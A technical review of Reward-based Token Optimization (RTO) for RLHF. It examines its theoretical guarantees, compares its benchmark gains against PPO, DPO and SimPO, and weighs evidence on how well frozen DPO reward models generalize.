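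Write $\hat\pi$ for the resulting policy. With high probability, its shortfall in the KL-regularized objective satisfies

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le 2\varrho\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^*}\big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi^*_\beta$ is the best policy under the true reward, and $d^*$ counts the states and tokens it visits. The first term measures coverage by adding up the uncertainty over a whole reply written by the best policy. If the pairs cover such replies reasonably well, this term falls as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so four times as much data halves it. The second term can only lower the bound.

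The proof splits the shortfall into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^*}[r-\hat r]}_{\text{(i)}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\hat r-r]}_{\text{(ii)}}+\underbrace{V^{\pi^*_\beta}_\beta(\hat r)-V^{\hat\pi}_\beta(\hat r)}_{\text{(iii)}}.$$

Part (i) is how much the reduced reward undervalues the best policy's replies. It is at most the coverage term, which includes $\varrho$ twice, once for estimation error and once for the deliberate reduction. Part (ii) is how much the reduced reward overvalues the learned policy's replies, and it is at most zero because of pessimism. Part (iii) compares the two policies under the reduced reward. The learned policy is optimal for that reward, so this part is also at most zero, and it equals the KL term in the bound.

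With pessimism, the data therefore need to cover only the best policy's replies, not everything that the learned policy might write.

### Two features that always occur together

The coverage term can remain large even with unlimited data, because pairs give information only about sums of token rewards. Suppose two token features always occur together, so that every pair compares a reply containing both with a reply containing neither. More pairs make the combined reward more certain but don't show how it is divided between the two features. With $\lambda=1$, however many pairs there are, the uncertainty of each feature stays near 0.71, and the bound for a reply containing both stays near $2.8\varrho$.

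An appendix to the RTO paper has a better bound for this case. Theorem B.1 analyzes a variant of Algorithm 1 that is pessimistic about a policy's total expected reward instead of about each token. Its bound is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le 2\varrho\,\big\|\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^*}[\phi(s,a)]\big\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}.$$

This adds the features together before measuring the uncertainty. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the bound is about $0.02\varrho$.

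Theorem B.1's guarantee would also hold for a sequence-level reward model that was linear in a reply's summed features, because the maximum-likelihood fit, the matrix and the expected total depend only on those sums. Theorem 4.2 also doesn't show an advantage for token-level rewards, since it gives no lower bound for a learner that uses a sequence-level reward. The theorems show that one token-level method can learn from enough pairs, but not that it needs fewer pairs than a sequence-level method.

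### The exponential behind $\sqrt d$

Theorem 4.2 gives the size of $\varrho$ as $\widetilde{\mathcal O}(\sqrt d)$, a notation that omits constants and logarithms. Lemma A.1 contains the full expression:

$$\varrho=C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\Upsilon}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \frac1\Upsilon=2+e^{-2HLB}+e^{2HLB}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The product $HLB$ is the largest total reward, positive or negative, that a reply can have under the assumptions. The square root of $1/\Upsilon$ simplifies to $e^{HLB}+e^{-HLB}$, which is about 3 when $HLB=1$, 148 when $HLB=5$ and 22,000 when $HLB=10$. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, offsetting a factor of 148 takes about 22,000 times as many pairs.

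The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, under which people choose the worse of two replies about once in 22,000 comparisons if their total rewards differ by 10. A difference of 12 would produce nearly all the same labels, so it is hard to estimate the size of the gap from the labels. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) obtain a similar factor in their bounds for preference learning. They call it a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley-Terry model and point to the same dependence across the theoretical literature on RLHF.

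The bound in Lemma A.1 gets worse as replies get longer. If each token's reward can be as large as 0.05, the total over 400 tokens can reach 20, which makes the factor in the bound about 485 million. Actual totals are probably much smaller, since positive and negative token rewards cancel. Jia and colleagues avoid some of the problem by limiting the total reward directly. The $\sqrt d$ rate is still informative only if the total reward stays moderate as replies get longer.

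### From Algorithm 1 to the version that ran

The practical version of RTO changes every step to which the theorem applies.

| Part of the method | Algorithm 1, with the theorem | Algorithm 2, in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Token reward | Linear in known features | Log ratio of two language models |
| Guard against uncertain rewards | Reduction based on data coverage | KL penalty |
| Sequence-level score | None | Added at the last token on UltraFeedback |
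| Policy | Exact optimum | Result of one epoch of PPO |

The KL penalty is a partial substitute for pessimism because it discourages text that is unlikely under the reference model. But it doesn't account for how many preference pairs support a log ratio, so two tokens with the same reference and policy probabilities incur the same penalty even if thousands of pairs support one token's log ratio and only two support the other's. The sequence-level score may provide some further protection. Zhong and colleagues relate it to earlier findings that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward.

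A more serious difference is that Theorem 4.2 assumes optimization has already reached the exact optimum, so it leaves out the optimization process, where token rewards should help.

Zhong and colleagues do consider imperfect optimization. If PPO finds some other policy $\tilde\pi$, the bound gains the term

$$V^{\hat\pi}_\beta(\hat r)-V^{\tilde\pi}_\beta(\hat r).$$

"DPO Meets PPO" cites existing analyses that control such errors for PPO and related algorithms, but it doesn't derive how the error term depends on where the rewards are given. To establish an advantage for RTO, a theorem would have to show that this term shrinks faster with token rewards than with the same total reward given at the end.

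Zhong and colleagues' theoretical case still has some force. Theorem 4.2 includes the KL penalty, which they say earlier theory on preference-based learning in Markov decision processes left out. Their tree argument also identifies a real benefit of local feedback, which is that one bad token can rule out every reply that shares the same beginning. They ran an experiment on smaller datasets to test both results, and RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. This agrees with the theory, although faster learning through shaping would produce the same result.

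The token-level description also helps when something other than the policy affects the text. Zhong and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which a random event after the first step determines the right second action. A policy that can react to the event earns a reward of 1, while one that fixes both actions in advance averages 0.5. The difference matters for a language model that uses a search engine, but in ordinary text generation the two kinds of policy are equally good.

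### Is learning from totals harder?

More generally, researchers compare *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback on the final result, with *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step. Jia and colleagues prove that, for learning from a fixed dataset, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as the number of steps grows, whereas the gap in Proposition 3.2 is exponential.

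Their method is straightforward. It looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then gives those rewards to any learning algorithm that expects feedback on every step. For a policy $\pi$ and data from a policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the error in the estimated value of $\pi$ is at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}},$$

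where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ reach the same state and take the same action.

An error of +1 early in a sequence can cancel an error of −1 later, so fitted step rewards can be badly wrong and still add up correctly. The proof shows that this can't happen too often when different paths pass through the same state. If many beginnings lead to that state and many endings follow it, the data contain various combinations of the two. The errors cancel in nearly all of these combinations only if every beginning has almost the same error. In that case, a new policy that combines the beginnings and endings differently also gets nearly correct totals.

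Language models lack this kind of overlap, because only one beginning leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for tokens, $C_{\text{sa}}$ essentially becomes a ratio between the probabilities of whole replies. If a new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each token of a 100-token reply, the ratio for that reply is about 13,800. Ratios this large make the bound for outcome supervision much less useful for chat models than for a robot that can reach the same position by several routes. They don't restore the advantage of token rewards, because standard guarantees for process supervision use the same coefficient and also become weak.

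The same work gives some support for using log ratios as step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantage function as the step reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward, and show that using a Q-function can lead to a worse one. The optimal log ratio in DPO is an advantage, with the KL penalty included, so it has a suitable form. However, they consider advantages that a learner estimates by continuing partial sequences and observing the actual outcomes, whereas a DPO model has to infer them from comparisons between finished replies.

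### When exploration changes the answer

For a learner that can gather new feedback, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from each trajectory's total reward alone. The amount of data it needs grows with $H^3$ and with a *coverability* coefficient, which measures how well a single dataset could cover every policy under consideration. A simpler version works when each action fully determines the next state, as it does in text generation. The paper also extends the approach to pairwise preferences.

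If the policy is unrestricted, the coefficient on a token tree is $A^H$, the same number as in Proposition 3.2. This is because for every reply, some policy writes it with certainty, but no dataset can give each of the $A^H$ replies a share larger than $A^{-H}$. The guarantee can be useful only if the policy is restricted, for example to stay close to a good reference model.

Chen and colleagues also prove that step rewards sometimes have an exponential advantage. In one two-step problem, a learner that sees only total rewards needs exponentially many samples in the number of features $d$. With a reward at each step, existing algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best result. The reward in this example is *generalized linear*, meaning that it applies another function to a linear score. Zhong and colleagues exclude such rewards by assuming in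 Theorem 4.2 that the reward is simply linear, a case in which earlier researchers had found efficient methods for learning from totals.

The same work also shows by counterexample that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because errors in the model may keep the learner away from the data that would correct them. The algorithm avoids this by fitting rewards and values together as new feedback arrives. RTO also learns its reward first, through DPO, and then runs PPO. It differs from the procedure in the counterexample because it collects no new human feedback after DPO, but it still has no way to correct the DPO model's mistakes during PPO.

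Some gaps are smaller than exponential but still matter in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyzes verifiers that check chains of $n$ reasoning steps and derives a data advantage for process supervision proportional to $n/\ln n$. That ratio is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The proof uses $n$ text generators that produce similar final answers but each make extra mistakes at a different step, so a learner that sees only final answers has to search for the faulty step. The advantage is compatible with the polynomial bound from Jia and colleagues. It also requires correct labels for individual steps, which RTO's preference pairs don't contain.

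Training on outcomes can sometimes teach a model about the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers verifiers that write out their reasoning before judging a solution. If the outcome depends closely on which steps are correct, and the verifier has no shortcut, then a verifier that predicts outcomes well must have learned something about the steps. Mathematics often meets these conditions. Chat preferences may not, because people can prefer a reply for its overall tone or length, which no particular token determines. If the same reasoning carries over to DPO, its log ratios should be more informative about factual or mathematical errors than about general style.

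### When a separate reward stage can help

RTO also depends on the claim that reinforcement learning can improve on direct fitting when both start from the same preference pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions it can't. Fitting a reward and then optimizing it gives the same policy as DPO if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's log ratios, the network can represent the best policy, and both stages find their exact optimum. Sampling from the policy creates no new human preferences, so reinforcement learning has no more information to work with than DPO.

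Experiments contradict that equivalence, and Swamy and colleagues investigated why. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for every method so that PPO couldn't cause any difference. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each post, a sequence-level reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the DPO model. Online training still performed clearly better, and it also improved policies already trained with DPO.

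Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A network may need fewer examples to learn a simple rule for recognizing good summaries than to learn which token to write in every context. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for such simple rules. This is a hypothesis about how neural networks learn, and their accompanying theorem shows only that the two-stage method is equivalent to direct fitting within that smaller set of policies.

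The researchers tested the hypothesis by making summaries about as hard to judge as to write. For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. It gave no improvement in another test, where the reward measured word overlap with a stored human summary, so any perfect judge would already contain the answer. On ordinary summaries, online training's lead over offline DPO stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data. These results fit the hypothesis, but all come from summarization.

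This account is less favourable to DPO log ratios than to RTO as a whole. Swamy and colleagues argue that a token-level reward of this kind is a Q-function, and that learning it is as hard as learning the policy itself. In their tests, restricting a reward model to a sum of token log probabilities made it less accurate on held-out comparisons, and adding DPO's reference model lowered accuracy further. But a much smaller sequence-level model chose among summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, which supports RTO's use of a 1-billion-parameter model for its final score.

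RTO's sequence-level score may therefore supply a judgment that DPO failed to learn, while the log ratios may help PPO find replies that score well. The score may also carry outside knowledge, since its network didn't start from the SFT model. Swamy and colleagues did not test these separate roles, because their online method compares whole replies and never assigns credit to tokens. If their hypothesis applies to RTO, RTO's lead over DPO should nearly disappear on two-word answers, and its lead over PPO with the same score should depend mainly on reply length and critic quality.

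## Measured gains over PPO and DPO

The main evidence for RTO is a comparison of seven chat models built on Llama-3-8B. One is the SFT model, and Zhong and colleagues trained the other six from it on UltraFeedback for one epoch each, using DPO, standard PPO, RTO and three variants of DPO that also use no reinforcement learning. R-DPO adds a length penalty. SimPO drops the reference model, scores a reply by the average log probability of its tokens, and sets a target margin between the preferred and rejected replies. TDPO, or token-level DPO, adds control of the KL divergence at each token.

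### Scores on two chat benchmarks

The table gives each model's win rates against an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, raw and adjusted for length or style.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| R-DPO | 18.34 | 12.03 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
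| TDPO | 20.13 | 11.97 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

RTO has the highest score in every column. Its adjusted lead over PPO is 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and Zhong and colleagues put these two numbers in the abstract of their ICML 2025 paper. SimPO is a much closer rival on AlpacaEval 2, where it trails RTO by only 1.5 points. It achieves nearly nine tenths of RTO's improvement over the SFT model without a reward model, a critic or any sampling during training. On Arena-Hard, SimPO is 5.8 points behind RTO and also behind PPO. (The text of the RTO paper puts the lead over the best preference-learning baselines at 2 and 4 points, which doesn't match the table on Arena-Hard.)

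Some of these gaps are small for benchmarks of this size. If each comparison counts as a win or a loss, the standard error of the difference between two models is a little over 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and about 2.4 on Arena-Hard. RTO's lead over PPO is more than three standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.7 on Arena-Hard, and its lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 is less than one standard error. The calculation is rough because all the models answer the same prompts. It accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs, and Zhong and colleagues report no repeated seeds.

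The length correction reduces RTO's lead over PPO on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.6 points to 7.5. Every model scores higher after the correction, which suggests that they all write shorter replies than the GPT-4 model they compete with. The correction adds 6.6 points to PPO's score but only 4.6 to RTO's, so RTO probably writes longer replies than PPO. The raw lead therefore overstates the improvement, and the adjusted lead is the better number to use.

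Scores from other papers are hard to combine with this table because Zhong and colleagues don't name the version of their judge model, which can affect scores a lot. *LSC-DPO* (2026) leaves Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation because earlier results for SimPO and another method used GPT-4-1106-preview as the judge. Its additional Arena-Hard tests use GPT-4.1.

Another group's results are a rough check on the DPO baseline. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 22.88 on AlpacaEval 2 for a DPO model trained from a Llama-3-8B SFT model, compared with 17.40 in the RTO paper. Its Arena-Hard score of 38.5 is almost three times the RTO paper's DPO score, probably more because the judge is different than because the model is better. The SFT models also differ, so this doesn't prove that Zhong and colleagues undertrained their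 DPO baseline. But a DPO score of 22.88 in their AlpacaEval 2 results would have beaten PPO and cut RTO's lead over DPO from 9.6 points to 4.1.

The absolute scores are also low by current standards. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a length-controlled win rate of 59.4 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model half the size, before any training on UltraFeedback. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 80.9. The RTO table is useful for comparing methods on one starting model, but it gives little indication of how good a chat model can be.

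### Learning from less data

Zhong and colleagues also trained RTO and PPO on fractions of the data and compared their AlpacaEval 2 scores. RTO reached PPO's final level with about an eighth of the data and kept improving as they added more, while PPO levelled off early. For scale, the UltraFeedback data in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) has 52,712 preference pairs. An eighth of that is about 6,600 prompts, or roughly 50 PPO batches of 128.

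Zhong and colleagues write that they used "only a fraction of the full dataset" and mention "fractions of samples" in the caption of their plot. It is unclear whether they cut only the prompts for PPO or also the preference pairs used to train the DPO model and the reward models.

The difference matters because it determines whether RTO saves labeling or only computing time. If the experiment cut only the prompts, RTO still had a DPO model trained on every human or AI judgment in the dataset, and the result shows that PPO needs fewer sampled replies once it has such a model. If the experiment also cut the pairs, RTO would need only an eighth as many judgments to match PPO, which is a much stronger claim. Without more detail, the result safely supports only the weaker claim.

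PPO's final score is also only 2.1 points above the 17.40 scored by the DPO model, which RTO has to train anyway. RTO's policy starts from the SFT model rather than the DPO model, so the experiment does show fast learning. It doesn't show that the whole pipeline uses an eighth of the data, because the pipeline includes DPO training.

PPO may have plateaued because its token rewards are too sparse for it to benefit from more prompts, as Zhong and colleagues argue, but an unsuitable learning rate or a poor reward model could produce the same curve. Extra reinforcement learning can even lower a benchmark score while the training reward keeps rising. In the Qwen3 experiment from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the learned reward rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval 2.

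RTO kept improving with new prompts, up to the size of UltraFeedback, but training beyond one epoch brought little gain.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

The summarization experiment is smaller. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on Reddit posts and their summaries, then trained it further on pairs of summaries that people had compared. To compare two methods, they had GPT-4-0613 choose the better of the two methods' summaries for each of 100 posts. They randomized the order of the summaries because GPT-4 tends to favor one position. The intervals in the table are approximate 95% intervals for 100 comparisons.

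| Comparison | Win rate of the first method | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| RTO against DPO | 61% | 51% to 71% |
| RTO against PPO | 67% | 58% to 76% |
| RTO against SFT | 67% | 58% to 76% |
| DPO against SFT | 58% | 48% to 68% |
| DPO against PPO | 59% | 49% to 69% |
| PPO against SFT | 41% | 31% to 51% |

The last row weakens the comparison between RTO and PPO. PPO started from the SFT model and lost to it in 59 of 100 comparisons, so training either achieved nothing or made the summaries worse. RTO's win rate against PPO is the same as its win rate against the SFT model. PPO can improve summaries when it works, so its poor result here may be due more to its settings or reward model than to where the reward is placed. The initial KL coefficient also differed, at 0.03 for PPO and 0.05 for RTO.

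The result against DPO is more informative, although 100 comparisons are barely enough to detect a difference of this size. Two equally good models would produce a split of 61 to 39 or wider about 3.5% of the time. The DPO model was apparently RTO's only source of learned reward here, so a policy that beats it has outperformed the model used to score it, as the formula for the optimal policy allows.

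RTO stayed ahead when Zhong and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is, so its lead is less likely to come from a temperature that happened to suit it. Testing several temperatures doesn't replace a larger sample or a second training run. The experiment also had no human judges, and Zhong and colleagues rely instead on earlier evidence that GPT-4's choices of summaries agree well with people's.

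### Other differences between RTO and PPO

On UltraFeedback, PPO used a higher policy learning rate than RTO, and its reward model and critic were 8B models, while RTO's were 1B. Uneven tuning is another possible cause of the gap. Zhong and colleagues list only one configuration for each method and don't describe how they chose it, so SimPO and PPO could both have gained from more tuning.

The variants in the reward-placement experiments all use the small reward model and critic, but performance still drops substantially when the rewards come at the end. Differences in network size are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

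### Tests by other groups

Other groups have found smaller gains than Zhong and colleagues did, and in some cases losses. None of the tests below repeats the original experiment, and each comes from researchers proposing their own method. They had little reason to tune RTO as carefully as that method, though the same is true of PPO.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* has the comparison that best controls for reward model size. Its reward models all start from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and are trained on the same preference pairs, and the policy is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. One PPO run uses a sequence-level reward model. Another, which resembles RTO without the sequence-level score, uses token rewards from a DPO model. The experiment also includes REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without a critic.

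The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2. The mathematics column is the average accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For QA-Feedback, a question-answering task, the score is the average from three reward models that assess relevance, factuality and completeness.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics | QA-Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
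| SFT | 22.40 | 45.33 | 0.547 |
| DPO | 24.98 | 48.98 | 0.553 |
| PPO, sequence-level reward | 24.33 | 46.74 | 0.561 |
| PPO, DPO token rewards | 25.76 | 48.03 | 0.563 |
| REINFORCE, sequence-level reward | 26.53 | 48.58 | 0.581 |
| REINFORCE, DPO token rewards | 24.51 | 47.55 | 0.558 |

PPO did better with the DPO rewards than without them on all three tasks, but only by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.3 on mathematics. The standard error of the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates is also about 1.4 points. (The errors listed for the length-controlled rates are mostly about ten times smaller, but the SFT model's is 1.38, so those errors are hard to rely on.) Nearly all of the mathematics gain came from GSM8K. Plain DPO, which uses no reinforcement learning, still had a higher mathematics average than either PPO run.

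The PPO settings may also have disadvantaged the sequence-level reward. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.9 and the GAE parameter $\lambda$ was 0.8, both much lower than in RTO. If the score arrived on the last token, as it usually does, even a perfect critic would have discounted it to nearly zero 100 tokens earlier, because $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003. Token rewards should have a large advantage under these conditions, so a gain of about one point is disappointing.

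The REINFORCE results support this suspicion. REINFORCE normally credits every token with the reward for the whole reply, so a reward given at the end isn't weaker for earlier tokens. Under REINFORCE, the sequence-level reward beat the DPO rewards on all three tasks and beat both PPO runs on AlpacaEval 2. DPO token rewards thus seem to help PPO mainly by making up for its weak credit assignment, and they can be the worse choice for an algorithm without this weakness.

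In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested token rewards that did not come from DPO. They trained reward models directly on preference data to score whole replies, tokens or short segments. Each reward model started from the same language model as the policy, so the three types didn't differ in size. On a Llama-3-8B SFT model, PPO with token rewards scored 23.84 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 26.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 21.20 and 18.7 for sequence-level PPO.

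On Phi3-mini Instruct, which had already gone through DPO, token rewards raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than a point and lowered Arena-Hard from 31.3 to 27.2. Segment rewards did best on both benchmarks for both models. These results support the case for denser rewards in PPO, but the benefit depends on the starting model, and rewarding every token isn't always best.

In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) used RTO as a baseline for their extension of it. For mathematics, they used the same SFT model as Zhong and colleagues and trained on 10,000 prompts from OpenMathInstruct. PPO and RTO shared a reward model, which removes one of the main differences in the original comparison. However, the DPO model that scored the mathematical solutions had been trained on general chat preferences from UltraFeedback. For coding, they trained Qwen3-8B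 on 5,000 prompts, taking both the prompts and the preference pairs from a coding dataset.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | PPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.4 | 73.9 | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K with a step-by-step prompt | 64.8 | 76.4 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 17.4 | 20.1 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 24.8 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 26.3 |
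| HumanEval, coding | 84.8 | 78.0 | 84.2 | 87.8 |
| MBPP, coding | 69.4 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 60.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 40.5 | 24.1 | 37.8 | 37.8 |

Jin and colleagues' table doesn't support their description of RTO as consistently better than PPO and DPO. On the first five benchmarks, RTO and PPO scored within a point of each other, and DPO beat RTO on four of the five. In coding, RTO solved six more of HumanEval's 164 problems than PPO but 40 fewer of MBPP's 500. RTO also did worse than the SFT model on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their RTO baseline for coding was "not uniformly strong".

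When trained and tested on GSM8K, RTO scored 80.2%, compared with 78.1% for PPO and 76.8% for DPO. The 2.1-point lead over PPO is only slightly larger than its sampling error, and Jin and colleagues trained each configuration with a single seed. RTO also took longer than PPO on the main mathematics task (10 hours versus 7).

This test differs from the original recipe in that it adds a language-modeling loss and a clip on the DPO reward that isn't in Equation 4.7. RTO also collected 256 replies at a time and PPO 512, so RTO refreshed its training data more often. That would normally help RTO, so the setup is a less likely explanation for the tie in mathematics.

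One additional experiment by Jin and colleagues is more favorable to token rewards. Their own method changes PPO's loss to give more weight to the parts of a reply where the loss is high, and they tested two versions of it with and without the DPO token rewards. On MATH-500, the token rewards raised accuracy from 14.2% to 22.4% with one version and from 15.8% to 18.8% with the other. On GSM8K and GPQA, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.3 points. But without token rewards, both versions scored below ordinary PPO's 17.0% on MATH-500, so part of the large gain there came from recovering accuracy that the new loss had lost.

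## How well a frozen DPO model scores new text

RTO trains its DPO model once, on a fixed set of preference pairs, then uses it to score replies outside that set. These replies differ from the training data even in the first round, because several other language models wrote the replies in UltraFeedback, while PPO trains on the policy's own replies, which change with every update.

PPO also makes scoring errors more harmful than they would be on a random sample, because it raises the probability of whatever scores highest. Suppose 1,000 replies are equally good and the DPO model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the top-scoring reply will be overrated by about 1.6, and PPO will train the policy to produce more replies like it.

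Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred reply the higher total reward, so random guessing scores 50%. This tests only the sum of a reply's log ratios, so a DPO model could rank every pair correctly and still assign reward to the wrong tokens.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO rewards with sequence-level reward models trained on the same pairs. They trained both kinds of scorer from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, separately on UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets. Each scorer then ranked held-out pairs from its own dataset and pairs from five others. The table shows the accuracy of the scorers trained on UltraFeedback, averaged over three training runs.

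| Starting model | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sequence-level | Other datasets, DPO | Other datasets, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

Across all three training datasets, the two kinds of scorer were about equally accurate on data like their training data, with the sequence-level model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the sequence-level model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. But both kinds lost 12 to 15 points in the table when the dataset changed, so the choice of scorer mattered much less than the change of data. Noisier labels in the other datasets may explain some of that loss.

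In a narrower test that is closer to RTO, Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts but collected new replies from two versions of Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 chose the better reply in each pair, and the sequence-level model again ranked the replies more accurately. It also did better when the researchers trained the scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles.

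One exception was a Gemma-2B DPO model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chat models. It scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, while its sequence-level counterpart scored 56.3%. When the training data was UltraFeedback, the sequence-level model scored higher, with 69.4% against 63.8% for the DPO model.

These modest differences in accuracy had a larger effect when Lin and colleagues used the scores for training. They started with a Gemma-2B DPO model whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.09. In each round, the model wrote eight replies to each new prompt, a frozen scorer picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the model on that pair. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.86 with the sequence-level scorer and 11.13 with the DPO scorer. The experiment used only rankings of whole replies, so it doesn't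 test the benefit RTO gets from rewarding individual tokens.

### Why new wording causes errors

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of scorer on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One of the six was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Zhong and colleagues used for RTO's sequence-level score. They tested the scorers on held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the replies, and on mathematics and code.

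| Test data | DPO reward | Sequence-level reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |

The DPO rewards were about 10 points better on mathematics and code, so they don't always generalize worse. RTO's policy, however, writes new replies to prompts from the preference dataset, which resembles the first two tests more than the third.

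The gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs was also much larger, at almost 11 points compared with less than 3 in the earlier study. Lin and colleagues had tuned their DPO settings for accuracy on such pairs, and the two studies used different models, so the size of the gap probably depends heavily on how developers train the DPO model.

Razin and colleagues explain the gap by what each scorer learns from a preference pair. In a simplified case, replies are one token long, people prefer "Yes" to "No", and training changes only the network's last layer, so the vectors the network computes from the text stay fixed. A sequence-level reward model computes its score from the vector for the prompt and reply together. Training it to score "Yes" higher therefore also raises the score of "Sure" if its vector is similar.

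In a language model, the last layer has a separate set of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$. With $h$ as the vector for the prompt, the difference between two log probabilities is

$$\log\pi(\text{Yes}\mid x)-\log\pi(\text{No}\mid x)=(w_{\text{Yes}}-w_{\text{No}})^\top h.$$

Training on this pair changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The weights for "Sure" and "Never" stay the same as in the reference model, so the two tokens have equal log ratios and the DPO reward can't rank them. Under these assumptions, Razin and colleagues prove that the DPO reward's accuracy is exactly 50% on pairs of one-token replies that never appeared in training.

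A frozen DPO model can do worse than guessing on longer replies. Raising the probability of one phrase lowers the probability of others that could go in the same place, including those with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained sequence-level models and DPO models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed. When the replies were paraphrased, the sequence-level models still ranked every pair correctly, but the DPO models ranked only about 2% correctly. Training on eight fixed replies is an extreme case, and the 60.2% result on reworded UltraFeedback replies is a better guide to RTO.

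A DPO model can judge replies well without being able to write good ones, which counts against another possible explanation, that it has to learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check but hard to find. A DPO model based on Pythia-1B ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the sequence-level model, but couldn't produce a single correct route. This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why reinforcement learning beats DPO, because that account concerns the policies that training produces.

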